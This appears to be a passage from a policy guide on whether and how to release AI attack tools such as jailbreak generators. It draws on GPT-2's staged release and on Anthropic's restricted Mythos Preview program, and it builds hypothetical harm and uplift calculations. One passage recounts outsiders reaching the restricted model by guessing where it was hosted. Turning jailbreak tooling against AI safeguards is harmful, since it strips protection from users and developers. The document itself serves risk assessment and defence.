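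Between release stages, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and let four research organisations study the unreleased full model. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, some forum users talked about misusing GPT-2 after the publicity in February, but OpenAI found no sign that they had the skill or plans to do it. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

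The partners' work was more useful for estimating marginal uplift. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase in size added 0.19 points, less than a third of the previous gain, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the full model. A credibility score is not a direct measure of harm, but an author who has trained a generator in several sizes can make the same comparison with attack success rates.

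Staged release can fail when each step is large. If a generator becomes dangerous only above some level of ability, the smaller versions will look safe, and misuse will start only after the dangerous version is out and nobody can recall it. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, makes a similar point in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), saying that gradual deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor.

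A staged release also needs a rule for when to stop. In August 2019 OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the full model, but the announcement set no threshold for either. Without a threshold, an author can interpret almost any result as grounds to continue.

As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, OpenAI took the idea of staged release from computer security, where a delay gives developers time to write a patch. No patch could protect readers from GPT-2's text, so OpenAI's delay had no natural end. An attack generator usually targets a system whose developer can respond, so the generator's author can tie each stage of release to a fix instead of a date.

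### How soon others rebuilt GPT-2

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, gives the best account of OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model. It draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. In June 2019, four months after the first release, a German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced that he had rebuilt the full model and planned to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used around $43,000 worth of computing. He estimated that the code OpenAI had already released was "basically 80% of what you need". His model turned out to be much worse than the original, and he never published it. He changed his mind after another researcher argued that publishing would weaken a norm of caution that might matter for later, more dangerous models. OpenAI's policy staff had not quite persuaded him that his model was dangerous.

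Two master's students at Brown University released their own version of GPT-2 in August, with weights that anyone could download. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 and noted that they had no previous experience in language modelling. By the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, theirs was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the next size down. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. Because of the Brown release, the public waited about six months for a model of this kind, instead of the nine that OpenAI took to release the full GPT-2. People who could train one themselves waited less, since OpenAI had spoken by August with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although it didn't specify which sizes.

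Two outside decisions shortened the wait. The Brown students adapted training code that the developers of Grover, a fake-news generator, had published in May, and reused many of its settings. Google also supplied free computing for the rebuilds, and one of the students told Shevlane that the company wanted papers that showed off its AI chips. An author who estimates a reproduction gap of $50,000 should therefore ask whether someone else might pay it.

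The cost of training a model also falls over time. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026, which means the cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. The expense of training is therefore likely to be only a temporary reason to withhold weights.

Shevlane concluded that other groups had undercut the staged release because too many people could reproduce the model. Coordination worked for a while among established organisations, with Hugging Face, the Grover team and the start-up AI21 Labs all holding back larger models at first. It worked less well with students, some of whom saw the secrecy as a challenge. Leahy said that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into "a myth", which made rebuilding it more attractive to him. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped build Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded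 the gradual release but questioned the fanfare. For a small attack generator, a high-profile announcement that the weights are too dangerous to publish may well shorten the time before others reproduce the model.

People still disagree about whether OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was worthwhile. In 2025 the company described its approach as outsized caution relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that OpenAI had released the model in steps, sharing lessons at each one, and was now implying that caution requires overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, takes a middle position. Clark thinks someone can correctly foresee a misuse and still have little chance of predicting when it will happen.

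The delay probably prevented little harm. A close substitute was public from late August, and OpenAI had still found no strong evidence of misuse by November. But OpenAI couldn't have known that in February, and for a few months the delay mainly hindered researchers who wanted to study the full model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access by organisation instead of by model size. Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic didn't train this general-purpose model specifically to attack software, but it was much better at finding and exploiting flaws than any public model at the time. The twelve launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and about 40 unnamed organisations also got access at launch. IBM announced in May that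 it had joined, and Anthropic added roughly 150 more organisations in June.

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London measured the effect in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, published in November 2026. Mosk studied the twelve launch partners and IBM. Simply comparing their disclosures before and after April would credit Mythos with everything else that changed in those months, such as improvements in public AI models. Mosk therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change among firms with access and subtracts the change in a comparison group. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic had barred from all its models since September 2025. The model is:

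$$\ln(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta A_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$N_{it}$ is the number of flaws in firm $i$'s products that became public in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for each firm's usual level, $\delta_t$ for anything that affected every firm that month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for chance. $A_{it}$ equals one when the firm has access and zero otherwise, so $\beta$ is the effect of access. The logarithm makes the comparison proportional. If monthly flaws rose from 30 to 72 at a firm with access (a factor of 2.4) and from 5 to 6 at a comparison firm (a factor of 1.2), the estimated effect would be roughly a doubling.

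Mosk's estimate of $\beta$ is 0.784, and $e^{0.784}$ is about 2.2. Firms with access therefore disclosed about 120% more flaws than if they had followed the Chinese trend, or about 36 more per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose by about two and a half times, so the extra disclosures weren't mostly trivial.

The calculation assumes that disclosures from both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. They had not clearly diverged in the months before access, and when Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared. Neither check can rule out some other change that helped large US firms in spring 2026, and the firms Anthropic chose were among the biggest software makers in the world.

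A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, partly addresses this.

| Outcome for firms with access | Compared with 267 Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.92 points, from 1.4% | Down 0.61 points, not significant |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.78 points, not significant | Down 1.24 points, from 1.9% |
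| Share already exploited at disclosure | Down 0.85 points, from 1.2% | Down 0.87 points, from 1.4% |

The 40% estimate covers only April and May, because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in those two months and grew later. I'd therefore attribute most of the gap between the 40% and 120% estimates to timing, though the 40% is itself uncertain.

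It is less clear how much of the rise came from Mythos. Flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which is good evidence that the model helped them. But those flaws account for only a third of the rise, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. Some of them may have worked for other Glasswing partners, since the project covered open-source software. Others may have used public AI models to look for flaws in well-known products.

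### Whether attackers lost anything

The fall of about two thirds in the share of flaws exploited within a month overstates the gain in security, because most of it comes from a rise in the number of flaws disclosed. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If disclosures rise by 120% and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.8% even though no attacks were prevented.

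The number of exploited flaws didn't change relative to the large non-Chinese firms, and Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. The counts can rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Attackers had probably developed most of the exploits they used in mid-2026 before Glasswing began, so any benefit from the extra disclosures and the early removal of flaws could take longer than six months to appear.

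The evidence on repairs seems contradictory. Mosk found no slowdown in fixing flaws that outside researchers reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes them on to software makers, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors also shipped fixes as quickly as before. Yet Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them by early June. Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to understand why.

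Both findings can be true, because Mosk's fix times cover only flaws that had been fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about six weeks, and that progress is now limited by how quickly flaws can be verified, disclosed and patched. Mosk measured only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so a large backlog could have built up without affecting Mosk's figures. Mosk also had no data on whether users installed the patches, and a patch protects only those who install it.

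Since 2021, China has required firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricted what they can share abroad, so Chinese firms publish fewer flaws. The design removes this difference as long as it stays constant. A change in the rules around April 2026 would have biased the result, but Mosk found no sign of one.

For someone who has built an attack generator, the study's main limit is that it compares restricted access with no access, not with open release. In the earlier formula, it helps estimate $r^{\text{private}}$, the share of attacks that developers prevent when they receive the tool privately. It can't estimate how much $r^{\text{public}}$ would differ, or how much attackers would gain from the weights, because attackers never officially had Mythos. Measuring those would require a model released to defenders and attackers on the same day. Mythos is also a general model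 that can reason about repairs as well as attacks, so a generator that only writes jailbreaks would probably help defenders less.

### Who pays for restricted access

Firms based in China or Russia, or owned mainly by companies there, couldn't get Mythos at any point. On ExploitBench, a US government test of how well models develop working exploits, Mythos scored 57.2, against 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the two best Chinese models available. Mosk found no fall in Chinese firms' disclosures, but those firms might have found more flaws with a better tool. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control set by a private company.

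Limiting a generator to leading companies can also harm people other than the companies left out. Two makers of home routers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, accounted for a large share of the study's flaws in Chinese products, and attackers collect routers like these into botnets. The routers' owners and the botnets' victims may live outside China. An author who limits release this way should check which widely used targets belong to companies outside the group.

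Outside researchers, many of whom earn money by finding flaws in large companies' products, had no access either. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to those who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code outside China. They did not become more likely to stop work altogether.

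If researchers moved to software that Mythos hadn't reached, restricted access helped some firms that were never given access. But the drop for researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code is small, about one flaw every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025.

### Three contrasting precedents

DARPA, the US military's research agency, instead required the finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws on their own, to release their systems as open source. This was easier to justify than releasing an attack generator, because the contest rewarded repairs as well as discoveries, so the systems also help defenders with repair, the slower part of the job. Most of the systems also relied on commercial language models, whose owners can still refuse requests or close accounts. At the final in August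 2025, DARPA reported that the seven finalists' systems had found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, and had also found 18 real flaws. These figures measure performance in the contest, not whether more defenders or attackers used the systems afterwards.

In August 2025, Microsoft publicly released the weights of VibeVoice, a model that generates long conversations in realistic voices. Within weeks it disabled the project's code page, saying that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. By then, as with ARTEX, users had copied the code and weights, and they kept their copies online. Microsoft didn't publish details of the misuse, so outsiders can't estimate how much harm the release caused or whether the withdrawal reduced it.

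Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could evade the software that DNA sellers use to screen orders. They told the software's makers, most of whom improved their products before the paper came out. The paper describes the problem openly, but the sensitive designs and some of the code are available only through IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard and checks each applicant's identity, affiliation and purpose. It can move material to a less restricted tier if the danger falls.

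These cases differ greatly in what their owners could still undo.

| Release | Who had access first | Wait for others | What escaped | What the owner could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Four research partners for the full model | Nine months | A rebuilt version after six months | Only the steps not yet taken |
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | No general release planned | Access by outsiders | Anyone's access |
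| AI Cyber Challenge | The competing teams | Until the contest ended | Not applicable | Nothing |
| VibeVoice | Everyone | None | Copies of code and weights | Its own download page |
| Protein designs | Approved applicants | Depends on the tier | No leak reported | Future access, but not copies |

### How gated access works

The tool's maker often decides who gets access. For Grover's largest model, applicants emailed the lead author, Rowan Zellers, who told Shevlane that he searched for their names on Google. A university email address helped. Shevlane calls this process very insecure, and someone impersonating a real researcher might have got through it. AmpleGCG's web form has the same weakness.

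Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each new organisation had to meet entry requirements. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name them. Secrecy may protect these organisations from becoming targets, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic left out an important defender or favoured its customers.

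Leaving the decision to someone else removes that conflict of interest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model. Researchers who depend on the maker for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and a board would make it harder for the maker to punish them. IBBIS plays a similar role for the protein designs. An academic team could ask a government AI institute or a security response centre to decide who gets access to an attack generator.

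Choosing members carefully doesn't prevent leaks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that people in a private chat group got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was hosted using information from an earlier breach. They reportedly used it for weeks, though not for attacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic found no evidence that the access affected its core systems.

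David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was that a chat group had done so.

OpenAI had faced the same trade-off with GPT-2, since each additional research partner increased the risk of a leak. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 11% with 12 organisations, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but even a much lower figure would matter for a large group.

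The harm from a leak depends on what the members hold. Outsiders who reached Mythos could send it requests, and Anthropic could cut them off once it found them. A leak of weights is permanent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered only a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but they were circulating as a public download about a week after the announcement. An author who sends weights to 50 approved applicants should therefore estimate the head start as if the weights will become public, perhaps within weeks. For hosted access, the author can assume a longer delay, provided someone monitors the requests and checks who is sending them.

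Much less is known about refusals. Anthropic publishes the regions it excludes, but none of the accounts of Glasswing, Grover or AmpleGCG gives the number of applicants refused or the reasons. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a program turned away suspicious applicants or approved everyone.

An author can test the process for reviewing access requests before relying on it. A colleague who isn't involved in the decisions could mix 20 invented applications in with genuine ones, some with no verifiable affiliation and some that imitate real researchers. If the reviewers approve 15 of the 20, the process mainly slows people down and records whatever names they give. The reviewers should also record how many genuine applicants they refuse and how long the others wait, because a small developer who waits three months for access loses much of the defensive benefit, even if the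 process stops every impostor.

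## Combining the estimates into a release decision

After estimating what attackers would gain from public weights, an author can then calculate how much defenders would have to gain to offset it. The example below does this for an invented attack generator, using only hypothetical inputs. A unit of harm could be $1,000 of losses or anything else the author can count consistently.

| Hypothetical input | Value |
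|---|---|
| Harm from existing attacks | 1,000 units a month |
| Groups that would use public weights | 40, from the first day |
| Groups that would rebuild the tool from the paper | 5, after three months |
| Harm each group does with the tool | 4 units a month |
| Period | 12 months |

With only the paper, five groups use the tool for the nine months left after they rebuild it. The uplift from the weights is therefore:

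$$U = (40 \times 4 \times 12) - (5 \times 4 \times 9) = 1{,}920 - 180 = 1{,}740$$

The 4 units exclude harm that a group would have done anyway with its old tools, which is part of the existing 1,000 units a month.

Existing attacks cause 12,000 units of harm over the year, so the total with public weights is 13,920 before defenders use them. Public release breaks even when it lets defenders cut that total by 12.5% (1,740 of 13,920) beyond what private sharing would achieve.

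### Judging whether defenders could reach the break-even point

Break-even analysis helps when costs are easier to estimate than benefits. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, applied it to a US proposal on the documents people must show at land borders. Nobody knew how many terrorist attacks the rule would prevent, so they calculated that it would have to reduce the risk of terrorism by 7% to 13% to justify its cost. Halving the assumed losses from terrorism doubled the required reduction. They stress that the method does not predict whether a rule will achieve the reduction it needs.

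The researcher who built the attack generator still has to judge whether 12.5% is realistic. In the earlier invented example of defensive gain, public release prevented an extra 2.8% of attacks, far less than 12.5%. Even perfect protection for the small developers would not have been enough, because only 10% of attacks hit their systems. Most of the gain would have to come from large developers, who could have received the weights privately.

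### When AI agents can rebuild the tool

If the other assumptions hold but AI agents let 35 groups rebuild the tool from the paper in half a month, those groups would do $35 \times 4 \times 11.5 = 1{,}610$ units of harm with the paper alone. Releasing the weights would then add only 310 units, and the break-even cut would fall to 2.2%, below the 2.8% gain.

The tool is as dangerous as before, because attackers do 1,920 units of harm with it in both versions if everything is public. Most of that harm now results from publishing the paper.

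| | 5 groups rebuild in 3 months | 35 groups rebuild in half a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harm added by the paper | 180 | 1,610 |
| Further harm added by the weights | 1,740 | 310 |
| Break-even cut for publishing the paper | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Break-even cut for adding the weights | 12.5% | 2.2% |

The figures for the paper assume that nobody else would have discovered the method that year. Independent discovery would lower them.

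An author who assesses only the weights could therefore find a small uplift and approve the whole release, even though the paper had become nearly nine times as harmful. The paper needs its own assessment, comparing publication with telling only the affected developers. The author should also finish the rebuild test before publishing the paper, because a quick rebuild makes the paper riskier to publish, even though releasing the weights with it then adds less risk.

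Attackers can also share what they rebuild. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* divides attackers into four types (ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors) and warns that the stronger types can publish modified models for the weaker ones. If one of the original five groups posted its rebuilt tool after three months, all 40 groups would have it for the last nine months. The uplift from the weights would fall from 1,740 to 480, and the break-even cut would fall to 3.4%.

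### Replacing single figures with ranges

An author rarely knows any of these inputs exactly. The simplest check is to change one input at a time and keep the others at their original values. The ranges here are also hypothetical.

| Input | Low and high values | Uplift | Break-even cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups using the weights | 10 to 120 | 300 to 5,580 | 2.4% to 31.4% |
| Monthly harm per group | 1 to 12 | 435 to 5,220 | 3.5% to 29.4% |
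| Groups that rebuild the tool | 1 to 35 | 1,884 to 660 | 13.5% to 4.7% |
| Months needed to rebuild it | 0.5 to 12 | 1,690 to 1,920 | 12.1% to 13.8% |
| Existing harm per month | 500 to 2,000 | 1,740 | 22.0% to 6.7% |

The number of groups and the harm per group have the largest effects. Existing harm doesn't change the uplift, but it changes the break-even cut because defenders can prevent more harm when there is more of it.

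In the table, the time needed to rebuild the tool has little effect on the uplift because the table assumes that only five groups can do it. With 35 groups, cutting the time from three months to half a month reduces the uplift from 660 to 310. Better AI agents would probably change both inputs at once, so an author should vary them together.

We can combine the uncertainties by giving the low and high values for the number of groups a 25% chance each and the middle value a 50% chance, and doing the same for harm per group. We also treat slow and fast rebuilding as equally likely, and assume that one eighth of the groups rebuild the tool in the slow case and seven eighths in the fast case. The average uplift is then 1,766 units, close to the original estimate. But the uplift is 435 or less half the time, and more than a quarter of the average comes from a 3% chance that it is 15,660.

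With more inputs, a computer can draw thousands of random combinations, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine types of cyberattack and split harm into four inputs that match parts of the earlier formula for $U$. Each draw took every input from a single expert, which preserved the links between that person's beliefs. All four inputs contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would still have left the total uncertain.

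A simulation can't correct badly chosen input ranges. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compared four release policies for a dual-use model at 2,048 combinations of inputs. Keeping control of the model was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide. Commey warns against reading these percentages as probabilities. An author deciding whether to release a model should repeat the calculation with wider ranges and report whether the decision changes.

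The input that most affects the result is sometimes less worth investigating than one that is easier to measure. It may be impossible to estimate the number of future attackers more accurately, but a rebuild test can distinguish an uplift of 1,740 from one of 310, and may cost only a few thousand dollars for a small generator.

### Treating rare, severe harm separately

Suppose the weights raise the yearly chance of an attack that does 200,000 units of harm from 0.1% to 0.5%. This adds 800 units to the average uplift, bringing it to 2,540. Almost every year would have none of this harm, but a year with such an attack would have more harm than the existing attacks would cause in 16 years.

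The 0.5% is also little more than a guess. If the true figure is 2%, the severe attack alone adds 3,800 units, more than twice the uplift from all the ordinary attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to account for such extreme events when estimating an average. They suggest modelling these events separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

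An author can therefore report both the average uplift from ordinary attacks and the change in the chance of harm above a stated level. The author should also decide in advance what increase in that chance would rule out public release, whatever the average uplift. Experts can help by assigning probabilities to several levels of severity instead of giving one average. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated a distribution of this kind for each risk over five years.

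### Asking experts for numbers that nobody has measured

No test can show how many groups will use a tool that isn't public yet. For inputs like this, an author can use expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' judgements into estimates with stated uncertainty. A small team could, for example, use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* describes for researchers in conservation.

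Experts first work alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values for each input, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. They then discuss their reasons as a group and privately make a second set of estimates, which the organiser combines. For the attack generator, the organiser might ask, "How many groups will use the weights in the first year?" and give the experts the evidence on misuse of earlier tools.

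A release decision needs more than a best guess. Murray and colleagues note that people tend to give the value they think most likely, which can be well below the average when the high values are extreme. In the ranges above, the most likely number of groups is 40, but the average is 52.5.

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate the risk from one type of ransomware attack, and nine took part. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. The work was also slow because each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round, so an author should ask only about inputs that could change the release decision.

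It is hard to know whose estimates to trust, so the organiser can weight experts by their performance on questions with known answers. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes a method that scores how often the truth falls within each expert's ranges and how informative those ranges are. Test questions could come from the exploit record, such as the share of flaws with a weaponised exploit that attackers used within a year. But someone who knows that record well may still be poor at predicting the use of jailbreak generators. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that experts who understand both AI development and a particular area of risk are rare.

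Language models are a cheaper source of estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports accurate and well-calibrated results from panels of simulated experts on three benchmarks and three reproduced expert studies. In Murray and colleagues' study, simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. In the example above, the quantity with the largest effect on the result is the number of groups, so an AI panel would be least reliable on the estimate that matters most to the decision. It could still help find gaps in the experts' reasoning.

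### When it pays to wait

Because nobody can take back published weights, an author who expects new evidence soon has a reason to wait. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* calls the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, meaning the value of what someone learns by delaying an irreversible decision.

In the running example, suppose that slow and fast rebuilding are equally likely and that public release would cut total harm by 8%, or 1,114 units, beyond private sharing. The author could release everything now or hold back both the paper and the weights for a month while running a test to determine whether rebuilding is slow or fast.

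| Net benefit of releasing the weights | Slow rebuild | Fast rebuild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | −626 | +804 | +89 |
| Test first, then release only if rebuilding is fast | 0 | +804 | +402 |

Running a one-month test first is better than releasing now, even though the average outcome of releasing now is positive. Before subtracting the loss from delay, testing gains 313 units because it avoids a release that would do more harm than good. A month's delay loses at most a twelfth of the yearly defensive gain, or about 93 units. If the test took four months, the delay could lose more than the test gains.

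Waiting helps the release decision only if the author expects to learn something from it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends starting with restricted access and releasing weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient time. That is sensible when misuse would be visible. But the use of a jailbreak generator leaves few traces, so six months without observed harm may reveal little. A rebuild test or a new version of the target would be a better reason to wait, because each gives a result by a known date.

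With private sharing, waiting mainly hurts small developers and outside researchers who don't have access. Commey points out that restriction delays only those who can't get a substitute. If a state agency already has an equally good tool, withholding the weights doesn't weaken the agency, but it may leave a small company unprotected.

Giving defenders access first helps only if they finish their work before attackers get the tool. Commey's formula for the chance of this is:

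$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the head start in years, $1/\mu$ is the average time defenders need to deploy protection, and $1/\lambda$ is the average time attackers need to get a substitute. If defenders need about five months and attackers need a little over a year, a one-year head start works 70% of the time. If attackers need only half a month on average, the chance of success can't exceed 9%, however long the head start. In the fast version of the example, the half month begins when the paper comes out, so the developers should receive the tool well before publication.

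In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled the release decision as a game in which an AI company decides how long defenders have a new model before attackers get it. They drew the models' abilities at random from ranges set by a panel of simulated experts. For each of four successive model releases, giving defenders early access was best in 80% to 95% of draws. For the most recent release, Claude Mythos Preview, the median head start was 12 weeks.

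This result applies only partly to an attack generator. In the game, defenders use the new model to write and test patches, and these two abilities had the most influence on how often attacks succeeded. A generator that only writes attacks can't write or test patches, so a head start with it is probably worth less to defenders. Landolt and colleagues also chose the penalty for delay so that the length of the head start would be a real trade-off. An author who assigns a different penalty could reach a different answer.

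Some developers already release models in steps. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, the company cited dual-use risks when it first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners. It then offered broader access through its own servers and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations.

### Common errors

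| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Counting all harm done with the tool as uplift | The estimate is 1,920 instead of 1,740, with nothing subtracted for groups that rebuild it |
| Crediting public release with gains from private sharing | The defensive gain stays the same when the author assumes that developers already have the weights |
| Ignoring the baseline | An expert predicts less harm with the tool than without it, and gives no reason |
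| Anchoring on the first number | Experts' estimates cluster around a figure that the organiser showed them |
| Varying linked inputs separately | Some simulated cases have more groups rebuilding the tool than using it |
| Choosing convenient ranges | The decision changes when someone widens them slightly |
| Assessing only the weights | A faster rebuild makes the whole release look safer |
| Hiding severe harm in the average | The report gives no probability for harm above a stated level |
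| Waiting without a purpose | Nobody can name the evidence that would change the decision, or when it will arrive |

### A one-page decision record

A short record lets others see the author's assumptions and check them later. This one continues the example, and all its entries are hypothetical.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline date | 1 December 2026; existing attacks cause 1,000 units of harm a month (range 500 to 2,000) |
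| Actor types | 25 ordinary users, 10 skilled developers, 4 professional teams, 1 well-resourced group |
| Uplift from the weights | 1,740 if rebuilding is slow, 310 if it is fast; wider range 19 to 15,660 |
| Uplift from the paper | 180 if rebuilding is slow, 1,610 if it is fast |
| Severe harm | Yearly chance of a 200,000-unit attack rises from 0.1% to 0.5%; the author's limit is 1% |
| Defensive gain beyond private sharing | 8% of total harm (range 1% to 12%) |
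| Release form | Hosted access for affected developers now; paper and weights held until the rebuild test ends |
| Warning signs | A leaked copy, an independent rebuild, or matching attacks in a developer's logs |
| Review date | 4 January 2027, or earlier if a warning sign appears |
| Outside check | A researcher at another university repeats the calculation and reviews the rebuild test |

The author should also reopen the record if the generator changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, training methods, model design, tools or form of release. For example, a new version trained against a different chatbot would need new estimates of uplift and defensive gain.

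The outside reviewer needs enough time and information to disagree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a simple way to check whether a reviewer is paying attention. The researchers secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all 12. The expert objected to all three false ones. One expert's success doesn't prove that the method works generally, but an author could repeat the test with little effort by planting two or three errors in the record and correcting them after the review.
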